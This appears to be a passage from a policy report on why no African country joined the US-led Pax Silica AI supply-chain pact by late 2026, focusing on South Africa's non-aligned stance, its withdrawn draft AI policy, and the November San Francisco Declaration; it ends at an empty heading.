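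A government that relies on Chinese loans and equipment has a reason to avoid a pact aimed at China. It may also be unable to afford American replacements for that equipment. Munga lists the cost and availability of American technology in Africa as a persistent problem that has helped competitors expand.

Australia and Chile both signed even though China is their largest trading partner, which weakens this explanation. Ten African governments helped found China's rival organisation, but they signed its agreement three weeks after the June summit, so membership cannot have kept them out of Pax Silica before then.

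Ties with China probably made Pax Silica less attractive to some African governments, but they don't explain well why more than 50 countries with very different economies all stayed outside. Beijing could have privately discouraged them from joining, but neither Munga nor Okolo describes this, and without a known case it remains speculation.

### Two earlier American pledges

Eswatini, a small kingdom bordering South Africa, is a precedent. On 15 January 2021, days before Donald Trump's first term ended, it became the first African country to join the Clean Network, an American programme to keep Chinese suppliers out of telecoms networks. In effect, it promised not to buy 5G equipment from Huawei or other Chinese vendors. Less than two weeks later it withdrew, citing "legitimacy issues surrounding the approval process", TechCentral reported.

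A government source told TechCentral that the acting communications minister had signed too soon and that the minister, Princess Sikhanyiso Dlamini, had intervened. Chinese pressure is an unlikely explanation, because Eswatini recognises Taiwan and has no diplomatic relations with Beijing. The episode better illustrates the risks of signing in haste. The American who signed, Keith Krach, held the State Department post that Helberg now holds.

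The second pledge, the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, went better. Kenya, Niger and Cabo Verde were among about 60 countries that joined the United States in signing it in April 2022. It was a political commitment to human rights, privacy and the free flow of information, and American officials presented it as a response to Russian and Chinese internet policy, according to TechCentral. It did not require anyone to replace equipment, which probably made it easier to sign than the Clean Network pledge.

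By that measure, the Pax Silica Declaration looks more like the 2022 text, since signatories can keep their Huawei equipment. The precedent suggests Washington could have found at least a few African signatories if it had tried.

### Would African governments have refused to choose?

African governments have been willing to sign AI statements with either the United States or China. In March 2024, Kenya, Morocco, Djibouti, Liberia, Côte d'Ivoire and Cabo Verde joined a US-led statement supporting a UN resolution on AI, according to the EEAS's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). Eleven months later, Kenya, Morocco and Djibouti signed a statement on inclusive AI in Paris alongside China, as did Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa and the African Union Commission. The list of signatories published by CNW (2025) does not include the United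 States.

Many African analysts recommend this approach. ACET wants Africa, China and the richer Western economies to cooperate on minerals, because no country can solve the problems alone. Bore's *Ignoring China Won't Help African Countries* argues for targeted partnerships and a realistic view of China's advantages in infrastructure and technology. Munga warns Washington that a message built around competition with China may work at home but is less likely to succeed in "Nairobi, Lagos, or Lusaka".

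The reluctance to choose between the two groups is therefore real, but it could have kept African countries out only if joining had required a choice. Washington's demand that countries choose became public only in August 2026, so an African government could have joined both groups in June and July, as Kazakhstan did.

The letter could make reluctance to join a much bigger factor in future. Kenya is the clearest case, since it had talks with Washington on both AI and minerals and was among WAICO's founders. If the State Department enforced the letter, Kenya would have to leave WAICO before it could join Pax Silica. Accepting an invitation would have had few consequences for Kenya in June, but could now mean an open break with Beijing.

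### What Africa wants for its minerals

The African Union has set out priorities on both AI and minerals, but it can't bargain for its members as the European Commission does on trade. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy treats AI as a means of development and calls for international partnerships. In April 2025 African governments signed the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in Kigali. It had 54 signatories, including the African Union, and announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, according to TechArena's *Global AI Summit Launches Africa's AI Declaration and $60B Innovation Fund* (2025). A fund that large needs donors and investors, so foreign partners remain essential to the plan.

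The main text on minerals is the African Union's Green Minerals Strategy, which gives priority to processing minerals in Africa and making more valuable products from them. The African Union endorsed it in 2025, according to the UNDP's *The world wants Africa's minerals. What comes next?*. Okolo adds that it has not been formally ratified, so it does not bind governments. The UNDP finds that governments still negotiate mineral contracts one by one, with uneven reporting standards and geological data scattered across national systems.

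This suits a buyer that prefers separate deals. Congo can offer cobalt and Zambia copper, but neither can promise a regional supply chain with shared power, railways and refineries. ACET considers regional cooperation the key to building one. In January 2026, the African Union Commission and Washington agreed to set up a working group on investment, trade and digital technology. The group could give African governments a common channel to the United States, but it does not give the African Union authority over its members' minerals.

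African analysts agree more on the danger than on the remedy. Zongwe and Manyonyi (2026), in *Can Africa turn critical minerals into green industrialisation?*, warn that the continent could again export raw materials and lose the jobs that processing creates. SALO's *The New Scramble for Critical Minerals* (2026), a southern African analysis, sees both more bargaining power and more risk. It also warns about European partnerships, whose terms it says are still largely set in Brussels.

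Noelle van der Waag-Cowling, of the Cyber Security Institute, told ISS Today that African governments should offer access to minerals in return for data centres and other computing infrastructure. The idea has some appeal for countries with little compute, but a data centre needs reliable electricity and paying customers, and its owner would still have to buy chips from abroad. A country with plenty of ore and enough power to run a refinery might do better to ask for one instead.

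American and African interests overlap most on refining. The Carnegie Endowment argues that processing copper in Congo and Zambia would reduce US dependence on a few suppliers, and makes a similar case for manganese. The Pax Silica Fund could pay for some of that work, but none of the economies the initiative prioritized for assistance was African.

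## South Africa's policy of AI neutrality

South Africa's government says it will align with neither Washington nor Beijing on AI. Communications minister Solly Malatsi defended that position to TechCentral twice in August 2026 but gave little detail about how it works. The country mines most of the world's platinum and about 38% of its manganese, so its membership would be of some use to a pact on AI's raw materials.

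### What Malatsi said

The fuller set of answers appeared on 20 August, three days after Reuters reported the State Department's draft letter. TechCentral asked about four things:

| Subject | Malatsi's answer | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with Washington | The government would consider any request "on its merits and through the correct diplomatic processes" | Whether anyone had asked |
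| Lead department and cabinet discussion | It would consider a request "at the appropriate level" | Both points |
| Investment | Spending by global technology companies "exhibits confidence in our current strategies" | Whether neutrality attracted that spending |
| Access to advanced chips | "Neutrality allows us to approach all considerations free from geopolitical barriers" | How South Africa would get American export licences |

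The first answer is ordinary diplomatic caution, since no minister wants to accept or refuse an invitation that may never come. The second is harder to excuse, because ministers could have discussed Pax Silica at any time after December 2025, with or without an invitation, and Malatsi could have said whether they had.

The choice of lead department also matters, because responsibility is split among several ministries. Malatsi's department leads on AI policy, the science ministry deals with China on AI research, and the foreign ministry handles relations with Washington. Other ministers are responsible for minerals and trade. If nobody is in charge, an American offer could go unanswered for months.

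On chips, Malatsi added that the government would keep trying to preserve access to the best available technology, but he did not explain how neutrality would help. The barriers to that access are American licensing rules, which South Africa can't remove by staying neutral.

In the earlier interview, published on 5 August, Malatsi rejected the idea that South Africa must align with either power, as van Rooyen reported in *Solly Malatsi stakes South Africa's AI future on staying neutral* (2026). The news site iAfrica carried the same message that day in Whitehead's *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side* (2026). Malatsi probably also said in the interview that South Africa "is not choosing sides" and that WAICO carries no binding commitments. TechCentral's later article quotes both remarks but describes them only as previous, without giving a date.

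On 5 August the American demand to choose was not yet public. By 20 August it was, and Malatsi's position had not visibly changed.

### Three meanings of neutrality

Malatsi's statements leave room for at least three policies:

| Meaning | Compatible with founding WAICO? | Compatible with signing Pax Silica? |
|---|---|---|
| Joining no bloc | No, unless WAICO is not a bloc | No |
| Joining any bloc on its merits | Yes | Yes, unless Washington enforces its draft letter |
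| Buying technology from all suppliers | Yes | Mostly, though signatories intend to reduce "excessive dependencies" |

South Africa gave up the strictest version of neutrality when it helped found the Chinese-led WAICO. Defenders could argue that WAICO isn't a bloc because it is open to every state, but a country that belongs to WAICO and not to the US-led Pax Silica is hardly equidistant between them. This may not be entirely South Africa's choice, since the US may never have invited it to join Pax Silica.

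Malatsi's phrase "on its merits" fits the second meaning best. WAICO membership is consistent with that meaning, but so far South Africa has shown only that it will join a Chinese-led group. An American invitation with attractive terms would test whether it will join a US-led one too.

The third meaning describes what the government and South African companies already do. Huawei operates three data centres in the country and helped build much of its fibre-optic network, according to Tech Policy Press' *South Africa has AI leverage. Its draft policy leaves it unused*. Microsoft plans to spend 5.4 billion rand (about $300 million) on cloud and AI infrastructure there by the end of 2027, on top of an earlier 20.4 billion. Google, Amazon and Oracle have cloud regions in the country too.

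Ministers also deal with both sides, through arrangements with China's Huawei and America's Meta that did not require South Africa to join anything. Science minister Blade Nzimande met Huawei after the World AI Conference closed on 20 July, according to the South African Government's *Minister Blade Nzimande strengthens cooperation with Huawei*. His department had signed a letter of intent with the company in 2025 on bringing advanced information technology to South Africa. Less than two weeks after the conference, another minister launched a public-service chatbot built with Meta. The Department of Public Service and Administration's *Innovation meets impact as Minister Buthelezi launches Batho Pele AI chatbot* (2026) describes it as available in nine languages.

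The foreign ministry rejects the word "neutrality". On 25 June, six weeks before Malatsi's first interview, it published a statement titled *Non-alignment must not be conflated with neutrality* (Ministry of International Relations and Cooperation, 2026). The ministry said South Africa would not let others pressure it to take sides and reserved the right to build relations "across the global spectrum".

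This is close to Malatsi's second meaning, but the wording matters. A neutral country is usually expected to treat rivals alike, while a non-aligned one can side with China on one question and the United States on another. WAICO is therefore much easier to defend as non-alignment than as neutrality.

### Why South Africa joined WAICO

Nzimande gave the clearest official account in Shanghai, although he talked more about China than about WAICO. He thanked Beijing for inviting South Africa to the launch and promised to help make the organisation operational, according to *South Africa, China deepen AI and science partnership at global summit* (2026), from the government news agency SAnews. He and China's science minister discussed joint laboratories, astronomy, quantum computing, cybersecurity and exchanges of young scientists. He also thanked China for supporting South Africa's presidency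 of the G20, the group of major economies, whose summit the United States had boycotted.

South Africa could have pursued all of these projects without WAICO. Joining probably helped to keep a useful partner friendly at little cost.

South Africa probably also joined WAICO to gain influence over AI rules. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an analysis by the South African foreign policy institute SAIIA, explains that BRICS wants to base AI governance in the United Nations rather than in bodies led by the OECD. WAICO is meant to support the UN's work and would give South Africa a vote. But joining did not mean rejecting Western rules. The communications department's April 2026 draft AI policy drew on OECD principles, the EU's AI Act and an American risk-management framework.

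Malatsi's point that WAICO doesn't bind South Africa to anything also helps explain the decision. The constitution generally requires Parliament to approve a treaty before it binds the country, so signing left the government time to see how the organisation developed. But Malatsi played down the significance of membership, while Nzimande promised to help get WAICO running.

### Relations with Washington

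The government was defending neutrality during its worst quarrel with the United States since apartheid:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2025 | President Trump orders a halt to aid, citing South Africa's land expropriation law and its genocide case against Israel |
| 14 March 2025 | Washington expels the South African ambassador, Ebrahim Rasool |
| 21 May 2025 | Trump confronts President Cyril Ramaphosa at the White House with unfounded claims of a genocide against white farmers |
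| 7 August 2025 | A 30% US tariff on many South African goods takes effect |
| 22–23 November 2025 | The United States boycotts the G20 summit in Johannesburg |
| 26 November 2025 | Trump says South Africa will not receive an invitation to the 2026 G20 summit in Miami |
| March 2026 | South Africa's presidency says France dropped it from the June G7 summit under American pressure, which France denies |
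| 25 June 2026 | The foreign ministry answers public criticism from the US ambassador |

The exclusion from the G20 was unusual because South Africa is a full member. The United States took over the presidency on 1 December 2025 and left South Africa out of its meetings from the start. The G7 dispute was less clear-cut because South Africa is not a member and had no right to attend. France also had its own reason for inviting Kenya, since the two countries were about to host an Africa summit together.

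The tariff hit carmakers and fruit growers especially hard, but Washington exempted many minerals, including platinum, evidently because it wanted to keep buying South African metal while punishing the government. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariff did not authorise it, but the ruling did not settle the wider dispute.

The argument over Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, falls within Malatsi's portfolio. South African rules require telecoms licensees to be 30% owned by people from historically disadvantaged groups. SpaceX would not sell a stake, and Musk, who was born in Pretoria, called the rules racist. In December 2025 Malatsi issued a policy direction telling the regulator to let foreign companies invest in skills or infrastructure instead of selling shares. Opponents saw it as a favour to Musk. In October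 2026 a TechCentral column was still discussing what South Africa should consider before licensing the service.

Starlink's case tests the claim that South Africa buys from everyone. The obstacle to Starlink was a domestic ownership rule that would apply equally to a Chinese satellite company. American officials could still see the rule as discrimination against a prominent American business. Malatsi's attempt to change it suggests he wanted Starlink's investment.

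In June, after Ambassador Brent Bozell III criticised South Africa's foreign policy, the government defended its independence, according to Channel Africa's *SA rejects US criticism, strongly defends non aligned foreign policy*. The foreign ministry found it contradictory that Americans objected to South Africa's dealings with Iran and China when the United States dealt with both. The ministry has a point about China, since the United States has approved advanced chip sales there.

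### Was an invitation ever likely?

The United States probably would not have accepted South Africa into Pax Silica, at least before August 2026. Sixteen days before the first signing, Trump announced South Africa's exclusion from the G20, and his administration was unlikely to name the country a "trusted partner" so soon afterwards. In November 2025, van Nieuwkerk's *Striving to Excel?*, a country study published by Harvard's Belfer Center, had already judged that the two governments were unlikely to reach an accommodation in the short term.

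On 22 June, three days before the Pax Silica summit opened in Washington, deputy president Paul Mashatile told a supply-chain expo in Beijing that South Africa wanted to process its own minerals, build factories and serve as China's gateway to African markets. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Beyond the Supply Chain* (2026), an American analysis, treats the speech as a sign of renewed partnership with China. The foreign ministry published its reply to Bozell on 25 June, the day the summit opened.

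South Africa might have struggled to accept an invitation anyway. Israel is a founding signatory, and South Africa has been suing it for genocide at the International Court of Justice since December 2023. Israel's membership need not have kept South Africa out, since Qatar signed despite its own hostility to Israel. But the African National Congress (ANC), the largest party in South Africa's coalition government, would have found joining awkward to explain.

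India's case is the best reason to doubt that South Africa's quarrel with Washington ruled out joining Pax Silica. India had faced American tariffs of 50% on many goods, but it settled that dispute in early February 2026 and signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 20 February. A trade dispute with Washington therefore didn't permanently bar a country from joining, and South Africa also had minerals to offer. But India's dispute was mostly about tariffs and Russian oil, which the two governments could bargain over. The Trump administration's complaints about South Africa included its land law, its court case and its treatment of white citizens, which leave less room for a deal.

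Malatsi's promise to consider an invitation on its merits is therefore easy to make. The government has not had to weigh American chips and investment against its membership of WAICO, and may not have to for some time.

### The withdrawn AI policy

South Africa still had no national AI policy in December 2026. Such a policy would be the natural place to set out what neutrality means for suppliers, data and minerals.

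The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a framework in August 2024 and received 32 submissions on it. Cabinet approved a full draft in meetings on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and the government published the 86-page text on 10 April, with comments due by 10 June. Under the timetable in the *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), the government was to finalise the policy in 2025/26. If that meant the government's financial year, which ends in March, the deadline had passed before the draft was published.

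Sixteen days later Malatsi withdrew the draft because its reference list contained fictitious sources. He said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). He later told Parliament that the drafters' use of generative AI had been irresponsible and that withdrawal was the only viable option.

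The political response followed party lines. Khusela Diko, the ANC politician who chairs Parliament's communications committee, accused Malatsi of looking for a "scape-bot", TechCentral reported. Public works minister Dean Macpherson defended him. Both ministers belong to the Democratic Alliance, the ANC's main coalition partner. Before the policy was withdrawn, the technology investor Stafford Masie had criticised it on other grounds than its references, warning that it put governance ahead of infrastructure and could end up "regulating away" South Africa's part in the AI economy.

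The replacement has been delayed repeatedly. The department first planned to release a revised draft for public comment in January 2027, according to TechCentral. In September 2026 Malatsi promised a new draft by March, as Schutters reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026). By late October the drafting team was working to a 30 November deadline so that the policy could go to cabinet by March 2027, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026). It is unclear whether the team finished on time.

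The consultation will therefore not take place in January. The public will see the text only once cabinet approves it for comment. *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that this will not happen before March 2027. If the government again allows about 60 days for comment, a final policy is unlikely before the middle of that year.

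Parliament knew no more about the redraft than the public did. In November, officials working on it told MPs that they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act, which, unlike a policy document, could bind companies.

Ramaphosa then promised a national AI action plan within 90 days, as Whitehead reported on 24 November in *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days* (2026). The plan would be due around late February 2027, before the redrafted policy reaches the public. This order is odd, since an action plan normally carries out a policy the government has already agreed. It could also mean that the presidency makes the first decisions about suppliers and infrastructure.

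### Foreign suppliers in the April draft

The April text is the only full draft the public has seen. The department called it a "point of departure" even before it was withdrawn, so the redraft may differ a lot. The text is still evidence of official thinking in early 2026.

On computing infrastructure, the draft policy mainly recommended working with international cloud companies and regional supercomputing centres, and using data centres abroad to reduce the strain on South Africa's electricity supply. It also set out "a contrary view", that relying on foreign infrastructure endangers sensitive data and that South Africa should invest in its own. That passage called for plans to reduce the country's "current hardware dependence on the US and China".

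In April TechCentral presented the warning about dependence as the draft's own position and left out the words "a contrary view". The mistake is understandable because the drafters worded the passage as an instruction and, elsewhere in the same chapter, recommended domestic infrastructure as their own view, to protect control over data. Apparently they had not decided how far to rely on foreign companies, or had decided to rely on them while also building domestic infrastructure.

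A government could keep health and tax records in local data centres and rent foreign computing power for less sensitive work. But local data centres still need imported chips and networking equipment, and the draft lists no alternative suppliers. Buying from both the United States and China reduces the risk that either could cut South Africa off completely, but it doesn't reduce the country's combined dependence on them.

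Other passages would affect suppliers more directly. The drafters wanted to protect South Africans' "data sovereignty" in public procurement, meaning the state would keep legal control over citizens' data when it hires outside companies. They also wanted rules on sending data abroad to prevent a repeat of "colonial-era data extraction". Neither passage singles out American or Chinese companies.

The draft also calls for "technology neutrality", a regulatory principle under which the policy does not prescribe particular technologies or service providers. This differs from Malatsi's AI neutrality, which concerns foreign policy. A government could apply technology neutrality and still sign Pax Silica, or follow a non-aligned foreign policy and buy everything from one company.

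The draft policy's infrastructure chapter has a single sentence on minerals, which says that South Africa should ensure the long-term availability of critical minerals and rare earths for AI. It reads as if the country were mainly a buyer of these materials. A government that meant to trade platinum or manganese for computing power would presumably have said more about what it wanted in return.

### The argument at home

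Foreign minister Ronald Lamola made the general case for non-alignment in September 2025, before Pax Silica existed. In *How non-alignment shapes South Africa's foreign policy in a multipolar world* (Lamola, 2025), he argues that non-alignment keeps South Africa "independent, credible and useful" to its own citizens and to Africa. He acknowledges that the approach carries risks and turbulence.

South Africa has good practical reason to put off choosing between American and Chinese AI, since it can't prevent a split between them. A ministry or bank that builds its systems around one cloud provider or model supplier will find it expensive to move, as TechCentral pointed out in April. If American and Chinese technology keep diverging, an early commitment could leave the country with the wrong equipment for a decade or more. Ralph Mupita, chief executive of the mobile operator MTN, has warned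 that a split in 6G standards could also make equipment more expensive for small economies, because each side would produce for a smaller market.

Malatsi's own evidence is weaker. Microsoft announced its 5.4-billion-rand investment plan in March 2025, nine months before Pax Silica began, so the plan shows little about how American companies will treat a country outside the pact.

Critics answer that putting off a choice is not a strategy. Gugu Lourie wrote in Business Day that South Africa deepens its dependence on foreign systems with every router it installs and every payment it processes. In *China v US in tech*, Lourie (2025) recommends "ruthless pragmatism", which means using cheap Chinese infrastructure where it is good value and American systems where they dominate, as in financial technology. South Africa already does something very close to this, so the disagreement is over whether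 the government should choose these dependencies deliberately or let them accumulate.

A group of South African researchers writing for News24 went further, calling the country's foreign policy outdated and often "messianic". They wanted it to serve national interests more directly, but warned that choosing a side could have major geopolitical and economic consequences. They were criticising how South Africa practises non-alignment more than arguing that it should side with Washington.

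Such critics can point to South Africa's relations with Taiwan. In line with Beijing's wishes, South Africa has pressed Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria, the seat of government, and downgraded the office's status in 2025. That September, Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa but suspended them within days. allAfrica's *A pragmatic reset to unlock South Africa–Taiwan tech cooperation* argues that Pretoria could keep its official recognition of Beijing and still give Taiwanese companies a stable office to deal with. Because Taiwan is central to chipmaking, this small step would make "buying from all suppliers" more credible.

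The most persuasive criticism is that South Africa has bargaining power and asks for little in return. Tech Policy Press makes this argument about the April draft, citing the country's minerals and its data-centre market, which was worth $2.16 billion in 2024 and is the largest in Africa. American and Chinese companies both want to operate there, so the government could attach conditions on skills, local ownership or computing time for universities. If the terms are too demanding, however, companies can build their data centres in Kenya or Nigeria instead. Platinum mines can't move, so South Africa has more bargaining power over minerals than over cloud computing.

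## September to December 2026: more signatories and a security agreement among ten

Pax Silica grew slowly in the autumn of 2026 and still had no known African member by early December. The bigger change came on 15 November, when ten existing members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which defines the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect and proposes five working groups.

### Paraguay and an uncertain 27th signatory

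Paraguay signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 23 October. The State Department welcomed it as the 26th signatory, according to IANS's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026). This is consistent with ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), which counts 25 signatories by August. Online lists showing Paraguay as a June signatory were therefore wrong.

The two governments agreed to explore using Paraguay's minerals and hydroelectric power for what the State Department called "super intelligence infrastructure in the Americas". They named no mines, data centres, companies or sources of finance, and the department did not say whether such projects would make commercial sense.

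Reports in mid-November put the total at 27. The extra signatory was probably Portugal or Lithuania. Some lists of 27 include Portugal, but they date its signing to 26 June, which would have made Paraguay the 27th signatory rather than the 26th. Portugal may have signed after Paraguay, or the lists may be wrong to include it. Lithuania's government was considering the declaration in September and could have signed in the autumn.

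None of the first 26 signatories is African, and both candidates to become the 27th are European. The known observers are Canada, Estonia and Taiwan. No African government was publicly known to have been invited by early December, although the State Department could have approached one privately.

Paraguay's admission makes it harder to attribute Africa's absence to its lack of a chip industry. Paraguay has no significant chip industry either, and Washington welcomed it for its minerals and hydropower. The Democratic Republic of Congo has far more important minerals and enormous hydroelectric potential, and it had not joined WAICO by August. But Paraguay's dams already produce more electricity than the country uses, while Congo has yet to build most of its potential capacity. Paraguay's recognition of Taiwan, which no other South American country recognises, may also have helped.

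### What the ten governments agreed to protect

Jacob Helberg convened the November meeting, which the State Department called the Pax Silica Founders Retreat. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signers as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

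The ten governments in the security agreement were the first ten to sign the original declaration. Three of them (Qatar, the Emirates and India) joined in early 2026, so calling all ten "founders" is slightly inaccurate. The State Department seems to have invited countries by how early they signed rather than by their importance to chipmaking, since it included Qatar but not the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

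The fullest account of the text is Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI. The signers refer to "Super Intelligence (SI)" rather than artificial intelligence, but the supply chain they describe is much the same. They want to protect two categories of assets:

| Category | What it includes | What the signers fear |
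|---|---|---|
| Sensitive technologies | Goods, software, materials, components, know-how, production inputs and manufacturing capabilities | Theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors |
| Critical infrastructure | Ports, terminals, transport, logistics, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them | Disruption, damage, hostile control or exposure of data |

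Sensitive technologies include those that could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage or endanger national or economic security. Not every chip or piece of software qualifies, but including economic leverage makes the definition much broader than a list of military goods. A process for refining gallium could qualify, for example, if losing control of it would let another country put pressure on its customers.

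The infrastructure category is broad too. A port can matter to the AI supply chain because it ships minerals, even if no chips pass through it. The signers also worry that data in logistics systems could reveal who is buying a sensitive component and where it is going.

### The five working groups

The signers proposed five working groups to turn these aims into practical cooperation:

| Working group | Likely work |
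|---|---|
| Pro-innovation policy frameworks | Comparing AI rules and reducing obstacles to investment |
| Adoption of SI in key economic sectors | Helping industries use advanced AI |
| Supply chain cooperation | Finding shortages and alternative suppliers |
| Safe harbours and supply chain security hubs | Planning protected industrial and logistics sites |
| SI security and resilience | Protecting technology and infrastructure from theft and disruption |

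The groups' names come from the declaration, but the descriptions of their likely work are inferred from those names. The groups could be useful even without much money. For instance, if Japan discovers that one of its chemical suppliers depends on a single Chinese refinery, officials from the other nine countries could check whether their companies have the same problem.

The first two groups have more in common with the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026 than with the Pax Silica Declaration, which took no position on how governments should regulate AI. A country that joined Pax Silica for minerals could now end up discussing whether its AI laws are too strict. That may be awkward for European governments, which have to apply the EU's AI Act.

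Washington has planned projects in the Philippines, Kazakhstan and Panama, but none of the three signed in San Francisco. Unless the ten signatories invite them, they will not be part of the group on hubs, which might discuss how such sites should work.

### Comparison with the December declaration

The ten governments had already made several of these promises in the original declaration:

| Subject | December 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
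|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | Reduce "excessive dependencies" | The same aim, through diverse and trusted suppliers | Very little |
| Assets to protect | Sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, without definitions | The same two categories, with definitions | More precise |
| Source of the threat | Undue access, influence or control by anyone | Also refers to hostile actors | Harsher |
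| Enforcement | Cooperate in enforcing "respective policies" | Stronger enforcement of national policies | Firmer, but each country keeps its own laws |
| Unfair trade | Dumping, overcapacity and non-market practices | Economic coercion, supply disruptions and non-market practices | Coercion is new |
| Access to technology | "Will endeavor" to give trusted partners access | Stresses the importance of mutually beneficial access | No firmer |
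| AI regulation | No position | A working group on pro-innovation policy | New |
| Organisation | None | Five proposed working groups | New |

The language is harsher than in the first declaration, and the founders had apparently removed similar phrases from a draft of that one. All seven have now signed a declaration that addresses economic coercion and hostile actors, though it still does not name China.

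The section on access is no more generous than before. The signers did not promise one another chips or exempt anyone from American export controls. The State Department said the coalition now had "a common baseline and a path to act on it", but the planned action is mainly to protect technology.

The declaration also has few immediate legal effects. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes it as political cooperation that does not automatically create tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations. For example, a Japanese company that could legally sell a machine to China on 14 November could still do so on 16 November. Any restrictions would depend on later decisions.

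### Is this an inner group?

The ten form an inner group in practice, though their legal duties are not much stronger than those of the other signatories. They have agreed on definitions of what needs protection and proposed a regular way to work together. The other signatories have not accepted those definitions and have no guaranteed place in the working groups.

Members of the group gain influence over what comes next. If the ten agree on a standard for secure ports or a list of sensitive components, later members may have to accept it as it stands. The European Union would have some power to reopen the discussion because of the size of its market, but a small mineral exporter would have much less.

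Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026) reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would probably join the ten signatories within days. Focal News is a weak source for this because it says the signing took place on Monday, whereas the State Department and other reports say Sunday.

It is unclear whether the three signed. Ten days after the retreat, a Chinese state newspaper still referred to the United States and nine other participants, but it may have been describing only the original ceremony. The European Commission was not among the ten either, and there is no confirmation that it signed later. A text on enforcing technology protections would probably revive its earlier concern about keeping control of the EU's own export rules.

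Dutch participation would matter most because the Netherlands controls exports of ASML's machines, so its views on which technologies are sensitive directly affect chipmaking in China.

### Could an outsider or a WAICO member meet the terms?

A country outside Pax Silica could meet most of the commitments. Any government can identify its important ports and power lines, screen foreign investors and enforce its own laws against the theft of technology. Poorer countries are likely to struggle to find the trained staff and money needed to protect a port's computer systems, for example, and the declaration provides no funding.

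WAICO membership would not automatically prevent a country from doing these things. The reported terms do not ban countries from joining other organisations, unlike the letter that the State Department drafted in August. None of the ten is among the 37 countries listed as signing the WAICO agreement in July, although some sources count Singapore as a member. The ten therefore include no clear case of a country doing both.

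If the ten defined "hostile actors" to include Chinese state-owned companies, a WAICO member with Chinese-run ports or Huawei networks could struggle to comply, and so could some of the signers. Israel signed even though a Shanghai port company began operating a new container terminal in Haifa in 2021, so the ten either do not regard all Chinese operators as hostile or have put off deciding.

Some governments would find the closing words harder to accept than the technical commitments. The signers say they "engage in this common cause as aligned partners". A country such as South Africa, whose foreign policy is based on non-alignment, could enforce every protection on the list and still object to that sentence.

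Kazakhstan would be the obvious test of the American argument that governments have to choose, because it has signed both the Pax Silica Declaration and the WAICO agreement. The ten would weaken that argument if they admitted it. Keeping it out while admitting several other signatories would suggest that the choice had become a condition in practice. Its absence in November does not settle the question, because the other later signatories were absent too.

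### The timing and Beijing's response

The signing came four days before Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Observers saw the declaration as a message to China, according to Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026). The Trump administration had been complaining that Beijing had eased its restrictions on rare earth exports too little.

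The declaration was a fairly low-risk way to send a message, because Washington could arrive in Shenzhen with nine partners behind it without having imposed any new controls that might endanger the trade truce. The signing evidently did not push Beijing into ending the truce, part of which Beijing extended later in November.

China's state-run Science and Technology Daily responded more harshly in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a short commentary published on 25 November. It accused the ten of building "an exclusive small circle" and of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". It argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signers' own companies of customers. The commentary carries less weight than a foreign ministry statement.

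"Blockading" is an exaggeration, because the declaration does not stop any trade. The warning about costs is more persuasive, because companies that give up Chinese customers have less revenue to spend on research. The signers presumably accept some extra cost to avoid depending on one supplier, and China's licensing of rare earth exports has given them good reason to do so.

### Protests in the Philippines

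Opposition was much more visible in the Philippines, where Washington wants an industrial hub at New Clark City. Focal News reported that tens of thousands of people protested against the project. The protests took place around an ASEAN summit on 15–17 November that Trump attended, so some protesters probably had wider complaints about the United States.

Police used force against protesters and made mass arrests. KAPATID, a Philippine group that supports political prisoners, said the number of such prisoners rose from 551 to 857 in one day. The count depends on KAPATID's view that those arrested were political prisoners.

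The protests matter to other countries considering a hub because the dispute had grown in the six months since the spring, when opponents in the Philippines raised concerns about farmland, water and national sovereignty. An investor deciding whether to build a factory there would now have to consider the risk of delay, whatever legal guarantees the two governments agreed on.

### Who pays, and who checks?

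Bureaucracy Times points out that the declaration does not specify how governments will carry out its commitments. It also does not specify how much American money is available or how Congress and the public could judge the results. These gaps matter more for a working group that plans ports and industrial sites than for one that compares export rules.

The State Department's proposed $50 million for cargo tracking would cover both the pilot in Panama and any expansion to other countries. The department has not chosen a technical standard for connecting the system to national customs systems, and has left applicants to propose one. This could encourage useful competition or leave partner countries dependent on whichever American supplier wins.

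The strategy on Pax Silica that a Senate committee has requested might bring some clarity, but a broad one could describe the initiative's goals without naming who receives the money. Before relying on the programme, foreign governments would need details such as which projects have funding, what they themselves would have to pay and who would own the systems afterwards.

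## What staying outside could cost South Africa

TechCentral wrote in August 2026 that countries outside Pax Silica risk exclusion from "the capital, chip allocations and processing deals that follow it". By early December there was no known case of South Africa losing any of these because of the pact. The warning is weakest on chips, because American export rules are more favourable to South Africa than to several signatories. It is more plausible for mineral processing, where Washington could one day steer contracts towards members.

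### American chip rules in December 2026

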